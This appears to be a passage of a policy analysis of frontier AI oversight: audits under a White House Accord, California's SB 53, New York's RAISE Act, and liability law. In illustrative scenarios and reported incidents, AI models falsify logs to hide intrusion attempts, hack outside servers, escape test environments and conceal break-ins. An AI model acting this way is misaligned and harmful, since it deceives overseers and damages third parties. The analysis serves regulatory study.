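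- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it gets into computer systems it should not.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An external auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company responds.

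The Accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force on 3 December. Stan lists them from the White House's statement. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then.

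A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because there is no deadline for finishing an audit. It has also agreed to hire its auditor at least a month before its minimum standards are due. Those standards are internal, so the auditor may be checking the company against rules the company wrote for itself. The auditor's job is not entirely clear either. The Accord calls for an assessment of whether the controls work, but according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditor would help to "monitor model safety". An auditor who did both would be assessing some of its own work.

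Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Another could submit to a far tougher examination, and both would have met the same commitment. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the Accord does leave these questions open.

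The Accord sets no penalty for a breach and creates no new legal duty, though it states that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that broke its promise could still lose customers, and the Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman helps to lead the Force, can act against companies that deceive consumers. The Commerce Department also has its export controls. But all of these responses depend on someone learning of the breach, and the Accord gives the auditor no clear duty to tell anyone outside the company.

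### What happens when the audited company pays

When a company chooses its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep it happy. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they were selling. If one agency refused to give the top rating, AAA, the bank could try another. Agencies gave AAA ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors who relied on those ratings lost heavily when the housing market fell. Kalkar and colleagues fear the Accord will repeat this arrangement.

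The crisis had many causes, so we cannot tell from it how much the method of payment mattered. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that gives better evidence. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, certain factories must have a yearly pollution audit, and each normally chooses and pays its own private auditor. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for a randomly selected group. They followed 473 factories for two years, 233 of them under the new rules.

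In the reformed group, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians soon visited some of the factories to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors whose figures came closer to the repeat measurements earned more. The other factories kept the old system, though technicians measured their pollution too.

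Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). The true share was 59%, according to the repeat measurements, so the auditors had missed or concealed at least nearly nine in ten violations. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain by carelessness. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited cut their pollution by about 28%.

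Random assignment makes it very likely that the new rules caused the improvement. But the researchers introduced the rules as a package, so the results don't show whether the central fund would have worked without the repeat measurements. A government that copied only the fund might not get the same improvement.

AI audits are also harder to check than pollution audits. A second technician can measure emissions from the same chimney and expect a similar result, but an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, and its score depends on how much computing power the tester allows. An inspector could still repeat an audit on the same version of a model with the same computing power. This would expose an auditor who had invented or softened a result, but not one who had used a poor test in good faith.

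In Gujarat, an honest report could also lead the regulator to close a factory. The dirtiest factories, which were most likely to be closed, made most of the reductions in pollution. Under the Accord, an honest report would go to a board committee, which could decide to release the model anyway.

### Who should choose the auditor

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system much like the one in Gujarat. The law would make AI companies pay fees into a common fund, on a sliding scale so that small firms could afford it. The fund's administrator would then choose an auditor for each job through competition or rotation. A company could object that an auditor had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay the auditor at agreed stages of the work, whatever the findings, and the auditor could not sell the company advice on fixing any faults.

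Each part has precedents. American drug companies have paid fees towards the official review of their products since 1992, and listed companies must fund the accounting oversight board. Neither arrangement lets a company choose its reviewer. The fees still make reviewers somewhat dependent on the companies, which is why Rasser wants Congress to fund a federal AI agency directly. Compulsory payment into a common fund reduces this dependence, because a company that dislikes an audit cannot stop paying.

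The Federation of American Scientists would give similar work to a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors against minimum standards, help new audit firms enter the market and assign auditors to companies. The main difference is that companies would choose whether to join and pay the fee. A voluntary scheme might get through Congress more easily, and a developer that joined could tell customers that it had not picked its own auditor. But the developers with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to stay out, unless customers, insurers or governments refused to deal with companies that had not joined.

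Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts, shows the limits of voluntary funding. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board's first six years, so the company could not take the money back after an unwelcome ruling. The board still depends on Meta to add more when the money runs low. A clearinghouse with only a few large members would depend on them in a similar way each time a membership came up for renewal.

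Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to give outside evaluators better access while still choosing who those evaluators are. In September 2026 both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with "employee-like" access. Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to provide such evaluations. Evaluators inside a company may see far more than visitors would, but there have already been disagreements over what they can publish. An auditor assigned to a company, rather than chosen by it, would face the same problem unless the law also protected its right to report.

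Auditors and developers have ties beyond payment. Few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, and many of them know one another, have worked for the same companies and have similar ideas about which risks matter. A fund that assigned auditors at random would still draw from this group. Kalkar and colleagues propose widening it by paying for training and certification, and barring evaluators from examining a company in which they or their close family hold shares. They also propose testing evaluators with practice cases, some hidden among real work, as forensic laboratories do. None of the institutions needed to certify AI evaluators exists yet, and Illinois's first audits are due in 2028.

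## State offices that receive reports and run public computing

Illinois, California and New York are the three US states with laws on frontier models. California and New York require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to a state office, but they don't require audits. Both states also have public computing projects.

### Why states act before Congress

Congress has passed no law that sets safety duties for frontier developers. In 2025 it debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, then dropped it. CSIS notes that the New York Senate approved the first version of its own law during that debate. A state can act without agreement between the national parties, and a large one can reach much of the industry alone. The Governor of California (2025) pointed out when he signed the state's law that Google, Apple and Nvidia are all based there.

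States can also try different designs. California and New York considered requiring developers to hire outside evaluators. New York removed the requirement after what CSIS calls "fierce opposition", and California added it in July 2025 but removed it from the final text. Illinois kept the requirement. If the Illinois audits catch problems that developers' own reports miss, Congress will have evidence for requiring audits nationally. But someone will have to compare the results, and the states keep most of the reports confidential.

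An office that only reads companies' reports can't easily check them, but university researchers with enough computing power could repeat some of the tests. States already pay for universities, and some are starting to pay for the computers, though this arrangement is still mostly a plan.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. The law, which took effect in January 2026, sets safety duties for developers and provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

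The safety half of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The bill calls such a developer a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

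A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it measures dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, protects the model from theft and manages the risks of using it internally. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

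Each company, rather than the state, writes its own safety framework. This resembles the White House Accord, except that the framework is public and the law requires the company to follow it. A company can still lawfully weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Members of the public can report them too. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks they find in their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries partly address the Commons committee's concern about internal use.

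Only the state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for breaching these duties. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold. The EU's maximum for a company of that size is about 3%. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can sue separately if a developer punishes them for reporting a danger to the authorities. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report.

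The legislature will receive four kinds of report, all due from 1 January 2027:

- The Office of Emergency Services reports each year on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies.
- The Attorney General reports each year on what whistleblowers have disclosed, also in anonymised form.
- The Department of Technology recommends each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developer.
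- The Government Operations Agency reports once on the plan for CalCompute, if the legislature has paid for that work.

SB 53 appropriated no money for CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. The CalCompute provisions take effect only when the legislature funds them through a budget or another measure, and it is unclear whether it has done so. If they are funded, a consortium of 14 unpaid members from universities, trade unions, public-interest groups and the technology field would first plan what the cluster should cost, who should pay for it and who could use it, and would then dissolve. The law gives preference to the University of California as the host and allows it to accept private donations for the cluster.

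SB 53's safety duties and its public computing cluster, CalCompute, have little connection in practice. CalCompute is supposed to widen access to computing and support research that benefits the public, but the law doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services time on the cluster or require the cluster's users to test frontier models. The safety duties apply even if CalCompute is never built.

### New York's RAISE Act

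New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and on 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced most of the original with text based on California's law. The act uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations for a frontier model and $500 million in revenue for a large developer. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it.

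The Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. The office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), hired its first full-time employee in September, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Marc Gilman, the deputy director, is a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company.

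Registration is New York's main addition to California's approach. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names its main owners and its contacts for official inquiries. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change. DIGIT opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026 and will publish a list of the companies that have filed. DIGIT does not have to approve a model before its release, so filing is not a licence.

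The penalty for not registering is small. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, DIGIT can charge a company $1,000 for each day without a statement, or $365,000 over a year, plus any fees the company owes. Large developers share these fees, which cover the cost of running the Act. Each of the handful of large developers will pay a noticeable part of DIGIT's costs, but payment is compulsory.

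For more serious breaches, such as failing to report an incident or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to bring these cases. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that hiring was still under way six weeks before the law takes effect. The Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, but it does not affect their rights under other laws.

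### The testing centre at Binghamton

On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). According to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026), the centre will bring together more than 80 researchers from institutions across the state. Its interim co-directors are the computer scientists Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University.

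The centre will test frontier models independently, study how they work and train safety experts. It will also explore how AI can speed up scientific discovery. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) adds that the researchers will look at whether people can manipulate the systems and whether the systems compromise privacy. This remit is wider than AISI's and much wider than the RAISE Act's focus on catastrophic risks.

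The centre will use Empire AI, a $500 million public-private computing project for research. *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the centre received $30 million from donors including Tom Secunda, who co-founded Bloomberg and chairs Empire AI's board. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the centre's backing at $55 million, which may include later contributions. The $30 million alone is about what CAISI has received since 2024, by Rasser's count.

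Public compute helps most with open-weight models, which the researchers can run and examine on Empire AI's machines. They would need the developer's agreement to get white-box access to a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The RAISE Act doesn't give them that access. Its provisions on transparency, reporting and registration don't mention a testing centre. DIGIT may pass incident reports to "other governmental entities", and a centre at a state university might qualify, but DIGIT doesn't have to ask for its advice. Hochul announced the portal and the centre together, but so far the link between them is political rather than legal. The Act also exempts the Empire AI consortium and academic research at the state's universities.

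Hochul has been much less supportive of private computing. In July 2026 she imposed a one-year moratorium on building large data centres in New York.

### One incident under both laws

A hypothetical San Francisco developer has revenue of $2 billion a year and an office in New York. Both offices use an unreleased frontier model to write software. At 9 am on Monday 1 February 2027, engineers find that the model has been falsifying its activity logs to hide its attempts to break into a power company's network. The attempts failed, and nobody was hurt.

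The developer must first decide whether this is a critical safety incident. California and New York use the same four categories. Three require death, injury or actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The false logs and the attempted attack probably meet this description, but a state office may never hear of an incident that the developer decides not to count.

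| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | DIGIT | Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | 72 hours: Thursday 4 February, 9 am | 15 days: Tuesday 16 February |
| If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours | The same |
| Who else may see the report | Other government bodies; DIGIT must consider telling the Attorney General | The legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies |
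| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation | $1 million |
| First public account | Anonymised annual report, from January 2028 | Anonymised annual report, January 2028 |

New York's reporting period can begin before the developer has finished investigating, because it runs from when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. California's begins when the developer "discovers" the incident, a date that is easier to dispute. Both states ask for the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The developer can correct the details later.

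A journalist could not obtain the report under either state's public records law. The secrecy is reasonable while other attackers could copy the method, but it lasts long after the company has fixed the problem. New Yorkers would first learn of the incident about eleven months later, in a document that doesn't name the company.

The offices must review the report, but the reporting rules don't let them order the company to stop using the model. If the company reported to neither state and published a misleading statement about the risk, the maximum penalties would be $2 million in California and $4 million in New York, assuming New York's courts treated the second breach as a later violation. Together, the $6 million would be 0.3% of the company's annual revenue. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million has the same duty to report, but the Attorneys General can seek these penalties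 only from large developers.

Reports from employees may therefore matter more than fines. A California engineer whose job includes managing such risks could tell the Attorney General that the company had kept quiet, and the law would protect the engineer from being fired for it. CSIS found no comparable protection in the RAISE Act, although James's office runs a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development.

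The definition would also miss some events that have alarmed governments. Nobody died when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The break-in might fit the fourth category because the agents tried to conceal what they had done, but lawyers could dispute whether they had deceived OpenAI or only outsiders. A similar break-in without deception would probably go unreported unless it caused catastrophic harm.

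### Burden and expertise

Developers and the White House object to having a different rule in every state. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation, and that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), also calls the New York law "another unique state standard" and lists the 72-hour deadline as one difference from California's law.

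Complying with two laws is not much of a burden for the companies they mainly target. A developer that meets New York's deadline will also meet California's, so the difference means a second form and less time to investigate. The White House has a stronger argument about who makes national policy. A developer is unlikely to run one reporting system for New York and a slower one for everywhere else, so New York may in effect have set the deadline for the whole country. The burden would also grow if a dozen states each added their own registration, fees and definitions.

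Both states have tried to limit duplication. Their offices can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead of the state rule if the federal one is at least as strict, though New York would still require a copy of each report. SB 53 also stops California's cities and counties from adopting new rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. These provisions weaken the case for displacing state law before Congress has a replacement.

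Lack of expertise is a more serious problem. DIGIT's first full-time hire was a compliance lawyer, and California sends its reports to an emergency agency. Neither is likely to know as much about hostile hackers as the NSA does. An official who receives the report about the power company would have to judge whether the model had made a clumsy attempt or had nearly succeeded, and the developer's few sentences might not give enough detail to tell.

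The states can reply that much of the work doesn't require such knowledge. A compliance lawyer can check whether a company published its framework and met its deadlines. Kaitlin Asrow, the acting head of the Department of Financial Services, also pointed to the department's experience of balancing innovation with safeguards, according to GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*. But if a company's framework promised to test whether a model would help with biological weapons, a lawyer would struggle to judge whether the company had done so properly. DIGIT would need technical staff or outside help to judge that.

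The Binghamton researchers could provide some of that help if the state gave them a formal role. States could also share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, as Keshav Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. This might reveal a pattern of similar incidents even if each state had received only one report. Either state can also send a report to federal agencies that have the intelligence to interpret it.

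### How far the laws converge

CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state laws and bills, the EU's code of practice and a proposal from Anthropic, and found four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. All except Anthropic's also required security measures to protect the models. The evidence so far doesn't support the concern that states are creating fifty conflicting sets of rules.

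California and New York are closer still. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* finds that they require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. The wording differs slightly, since New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", but whole pages of the two laws match. The match was deliberate, and Hochul described the result as "a unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. New York's original version had required a "safety and security protocol". A lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says the framework that replaced it puts more emphasis on assessing and reducing risk.

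The remaining differences are mostly administrative. New York adds registration, fees, higher fines and a shorter deadline, while California adds protection for whistleblowers. New York's office must also agree to any change to the quarterly schedule for reports on internal use, whereas California lets the developer set the schedule.

The states have converged partly by requiring less of developers. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mainly makes their existing practice compulsory and consistent. The low burden helps the states answer the White House, but it also means that agreement between the laws is not evidence that they are strict enough. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that both laws could still be prime targets for a federal challenge.

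The agreement may not last. CSIS found that the "kill switch" requirement in SB 1047 had lost support by June 2026. By September, after several AI agents had escaped from their test environments, Hochul said New York could look into requiring one, and Newsom's proposals included one. If only one of the two states adopted the requirement, their rules for developers would differ by much more than twelve days on a reporting deadline.

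## The case for existing regulators and liability instead of a new body

Opponents of new AI oversight bodies would rather use the courts and the regulators of medicine, finance and personal data, which already have staff and legal powers. New York's office for frontier AI, by contrast, hired its first full-time employee about nine months after the governor signed the law that created it. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks both argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that AI will be safest when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

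### Why not create a new body

Most of the harm from a general-purpose model occurs in particular uses, such as when it misses a tumour in a hospital, turns down a borrower at a bank or leaks a shop's customer records. Medical regulators already know what evidence to demand for a new diagnostic tool. Financial supervisors dealt with unfair lending long before AI, and data protection authorities can act against a company that misuses personal data, whatever software it used. A new AI regulator would have to acquire all this expertise or defer to the bodies that have it, and a company selling AI to hospitals might have to satisfy two regulators that disagreed. Britain has no AI regulator and largely relies on existing ones, each applying its own law.

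A licensing agency also has to predict harm before release, and its officials are more likely to be blamed for approving a dangerous product than for delaying a useful one. Under a liability system, a developer doesn't need permission to release a model, but the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to look for faults, and it knows its model better than an official could. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley rely on this incentive in a 2025 bill that would let people sue AI companies over defective products. The Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, accuses developers of putting speed to market ahead of safety. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Hawley's office, Durbin predicts that "opening the courtroom" will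 force companies to build safer products.

Courts can also act sooner than a new regulator, as Abraham (2026) and the legal scholar Catherine Sharkey argue in *Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do*. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, which did not require an AI regulator. According to Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, the court rejected Google's defence that users could check the answers themselves, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business.

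Some critics mainly distrust official discretion. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, faulted the June shutdown of Anthropic's models on whether the rules were public, whether the company could know them in advance and whether officials had clear authority. Lawsuits raise fewer concerns about secrecy and authority, because a judge usually hears both sides in public and gives reasons. But they give developers less notice than a published rule, since a developer may learn what counted as reasonable care only after the harm. Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, a newsletter post on the same shutdown, also warns against a licensing agency like the US Food and Drug Administration. Both critics still want Congress to pass a law on frontier models, so neither would leave everything to the courts.

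### Proving negligence

To win a negligence claim, an injured person must prove that the defendant had a duty to take care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss the law recognises.

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI purchasing agent that a small software firm built on a frontier model. The agent can't find out when a delivery will arrive, so it breaks into a freight company's server and wipes the company's records. The freight company has never dealt with the wholesaler, the software firm or the model's developer. It loses $2 million, mostly in cancelled orders, and sues the model's developer.

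A duty of care may be easier to establish than recoverable loss. Agents have broken into other people's computers before, so a developer can foresee that it will happen again. But American courts often refuse negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss, so the company might recover the cost of repairing its server but not the income lost from cancelled orders.

To decide whether a developer breached its duty of care, the court needs to know what a careful developer would have done. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand wrote the test as an inequality: a defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. Suppose the developer skipped a round of safety training that would have cost $5 million. Skipping it was negligent if the training would have reduced the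 expected harm by more than $5 million. Nobody outside the company is likely to know whether it would have, and the developer may not know either.

Causation is even harder to prove. If, in the developer's tests, the agent breaks into outside servers in 3 of every 1,000 difficult tasks, and in 2 of every 1,000 after the extra training, the training would have prevented one break-in in three. The chance that it would have prevented this one is therefore about 33%, and a civil claimant normally has to show more than 50%. The freight company would lose, even though the developer's choice raised the risk by half. If the untrained agent had broken in 5 times per 1,000 tasks, the chance would be (5 − 2) ÷ 5, or 60%, and the company could win. In general, omitting the precaution must have more than doubled the risk for the claimant to win.

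Those test results belong to the developer, whereas anyone could read the summary in the German case. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, calls proof of negligence or defect an "impossible burden" when the evidence sits inside a few companies' laboratories. That is somewhat overstated, because an American court can order a defendant to produce documents once a case gets far enough. But the documents may not exist. Charles (2026), in *The Real Problem with AI Might Be a Legal One*, points out that when one automated system acts on the output of another, nobody may have recorded the evidence linking the harm to a careless decision. The software firm's instructions or the wholesaler's settings could also have caused the break-in.

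Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, writes in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that negligence may be the wrong framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from AI agents. Under negligence, a developer that did the training and took every other sensible precaution would owe the freight company nothing after a break-in.

### Proving a defect

In a product liability case, the court looks mainly at the product instead of the developer's conduct. According to slides from George Mason University (2026), most US states recognise strict liability for products, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was careful. The claimant must first persuade the court that the AI system is a product rather than a service or a form of speech.

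In 2025, the judge in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a 14-year-old user's suicide, let a product liability claim go ahead. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the judge accepted that the chatbot app could be a product and that the claims concerned its design, not the ideas it expressed. The same year, seven lawsuits in California accused OpenAI of causing or contributing to users' suicides. But as of December 2025, no court had decided liability in the chatbot cases, according to Bexis (2025), who writes for a product liability defence blog.

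Even if the model is a product, the freight company would need to identify a defect. It could argue that the design was unsafe without the extra training, but many American courts would ask whether a reasonable alternative design existed, which would reopen the dispute over costs and benefits. A claim for failure to warn would be difficult because the developer had no dealings with the freight company and could only have warned the software firm.

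### The October 2026 draft and its rivals

On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill on harm by AI agents, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service). Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties such as the freight company to sue developers. According to Stanciuc, a developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care.

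About a week earlier, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which deals with hacking. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the act would make developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) supports liability but thinks it needs three changes first. This weakens Bessent's claim that existing laws are enough.

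The table applies each rule to the freight company's claim against the developer.

| Rule | When the developer is liable | The freight company's position |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Its carelessness caused the loss | Must prove that the missing training made the difference |
| AI LEAD Act (bill, 2025) | Negligent design or failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous defect | Must prove carelessness or a defect |
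| AI Agent Accountability Act (bill, 2026) | It did not put reasonable limits on the model's hacking skills | Must prove that the limits were inadequate |
| CLAIM Act (draft, October 2026) | An agent causes harm, even if the developer took reasonable care | Need not prove carelessness |
| Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill (model text, 2026) | One of the most powerful systems causes catastrophic harm | No claim, because the loss is too small |

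Trahan's rule would change what the freight company has to prove about causation as well as breach. If the developer answers for whatever its agent does, the company has to show that the agent wiped the records, but not that better training would have stopped it, so the 33% problem disappears. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) describes strict liability as generally moving risk from society to the companies that hope to profit.

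The drawback is that developers might have to pay damages for the carelessness of customers they cannot supervise, and would probably raise prices or refuse some uses. Developers of open-weight models would be especially exposed because they cannot monitor their users at all. In a law journal comment, Pearson (2026) makes a similar proposal, which would shield end users from negligence claims because they cannot predict what a model will do. But a wholesaler with such a shield would have less reason to check its purchasing agent's settings.

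Trahan supports liability alongside oversight. She also backs the Great American AI Act. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) lists the Act's other duties as safety plans, incident reports and third-party audits, with civil penalties for companies that ignore them.

### What the Joint Committee on Human Rights found

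The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights tested the claim that existing regulators can cope with AI. It took evidence from regulators, developers, academics and the AI minister over ten sessions, and reported on 14 September 2026 that the law was "patchy and confused". Because nobody coordinates the existing regulators, people can suffer harm that falls between two regulators' remits and get no redress.

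Its evidence also bears on lawsuits, because people often don't know that an AI system has affected them, and the systems are too opaque to show why they produced a result. A worker whom software has flagged for discipline can hardly sue over the score if nobody has told them about it. Errors can also affect a very large number of people before anyone complains.

The committee also objected to developers' freedom to pass liability on to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. An employer that buys the flagging software may be liable to the worker, though it did not choose the training data and cannot retrain the model. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever can best prevent the harm. A contract between a developer and a deployer doesn't normally stop an injured third party from suing the developer, but it can stop the deployer from recovering from the developer the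 damages it has paid, which gives the developer less reason to fix the fault. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void contracts that offload a frontier developer's liability in this way and treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably.

The AI Bill that the committee wants would create a new regulator, ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate the rest according to risk, with strong sanctions. A regulator for hospitals or employers has authority over the organisation that uses a model but often has little over the company that built it, even if it understands well how the model is used. This is a better reason for a new regulator than the lack of coordination, which would not justify one on its own because ministers could appoint a coordinator or let regulators share cases.

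### When damages come too late

Courts award damages after harm has occurred. In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's models without waiting for harm, and Sacks defended the order even though he prefers liability to new rules.

Compensation also cannot undo a death, and a company can pay only what it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion plans a release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected cost is $50 million. It would save money by skipping a $100 million precaution that removed the danger entirely, although the public would be far better off with it. Strict liability doesn't help here, because it removes the need to prove negligence but doesn't increase the amount the company can pay.

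In a statement to US senators, the Institute for Law & AI expected existing law to work well in some respects but warned that courts may respond slowly because they can only decide the cases before them. It also expected the law to do too little to deter malicious use. A terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon is unlikely to pay damages, and the developer can argue that the terrorist's crime, not its own carelessness, caused any deaths.

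Compulsory insurance is one reply. If the developer had to insure the full $500 billion, a fair premium would start at about $500 million. An insurer that could verify the $100 million precaution would charge much less once the developer took it, which would give the developer a reason to pay for it. But few insurers could cover such a sum, and they have no record of past AI catastrophes to base a price on. American nuclear operators have faced a similar problem since the 1950s. They must carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a large accident, but the law caps their total liability, so the public bears some of the risk. An AI insurer would also need to examine models and check safeguards, which is much of what an oversight body does.

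Courts could instead charge developers for near misses through punitive damages, which are added to compensation. In the example, the developer would not pay for $450 million of the expected harm. If the release had a 1 in 10 chance of first causing a smaller accident and a lawsuit, the punitive award in that lawsuit would have to be $4.5 billion to cover this amount. For a loss like the freight company's, that is 2,250 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more will be constitutional, so judges could not adopt this remedy on their own.

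The more practical reply is to strengthen existing regulators. A legislature could give them the power to demand documents from model developers as well as deployers, money for technical staff, and advice from an institute such as AISI. This would address much of the Joint Committee's criticism without a new body, and it would be well suited to harms in hospitals, banks and workplaces, where the regulators' experience matters most.

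Regulators of particular sectors would not cover a model that causes harm before anyone has put it to a particular use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of OpenAI's own evaluation, so no regulator of medicine or finance had a reason to monitor them. Hugging Face could sue for its losses, but a lawsuit could not have stopped the break-in. Preventing another one requires authority over how developers test and contain their models. A government could give that authority to an existing regulator, but it would have to hire much the same experts and create much the same legal powers as for a new body.

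## Whether companies' cooperation is enough

Governments without statutory power over developers depend on them to open their models to testers and report their own accidents. Supporters of voluntary access expect developers to keep doing both, because developers get free expert testing, and refusing would damage goodwill and might prompt the law they hope to avoid. Supporters of statutory power expect developers to cooperate when it is easy and refuse when the stakes are highest, for example when a test might delay a very valuable model.

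People who think companies' cooperation is enough and people who don't would both predict cooperation on most models, so the overall rate of cooperation is weak evidence for either view. A developer that opened 19 of its 20 models to testers and withheld the most dangerous one would have cooperated 95% of the time and still defeated the purpose of the tests. The evidence that matters is whether developers cooperate on the few models for which a bad result would be expensive for them.

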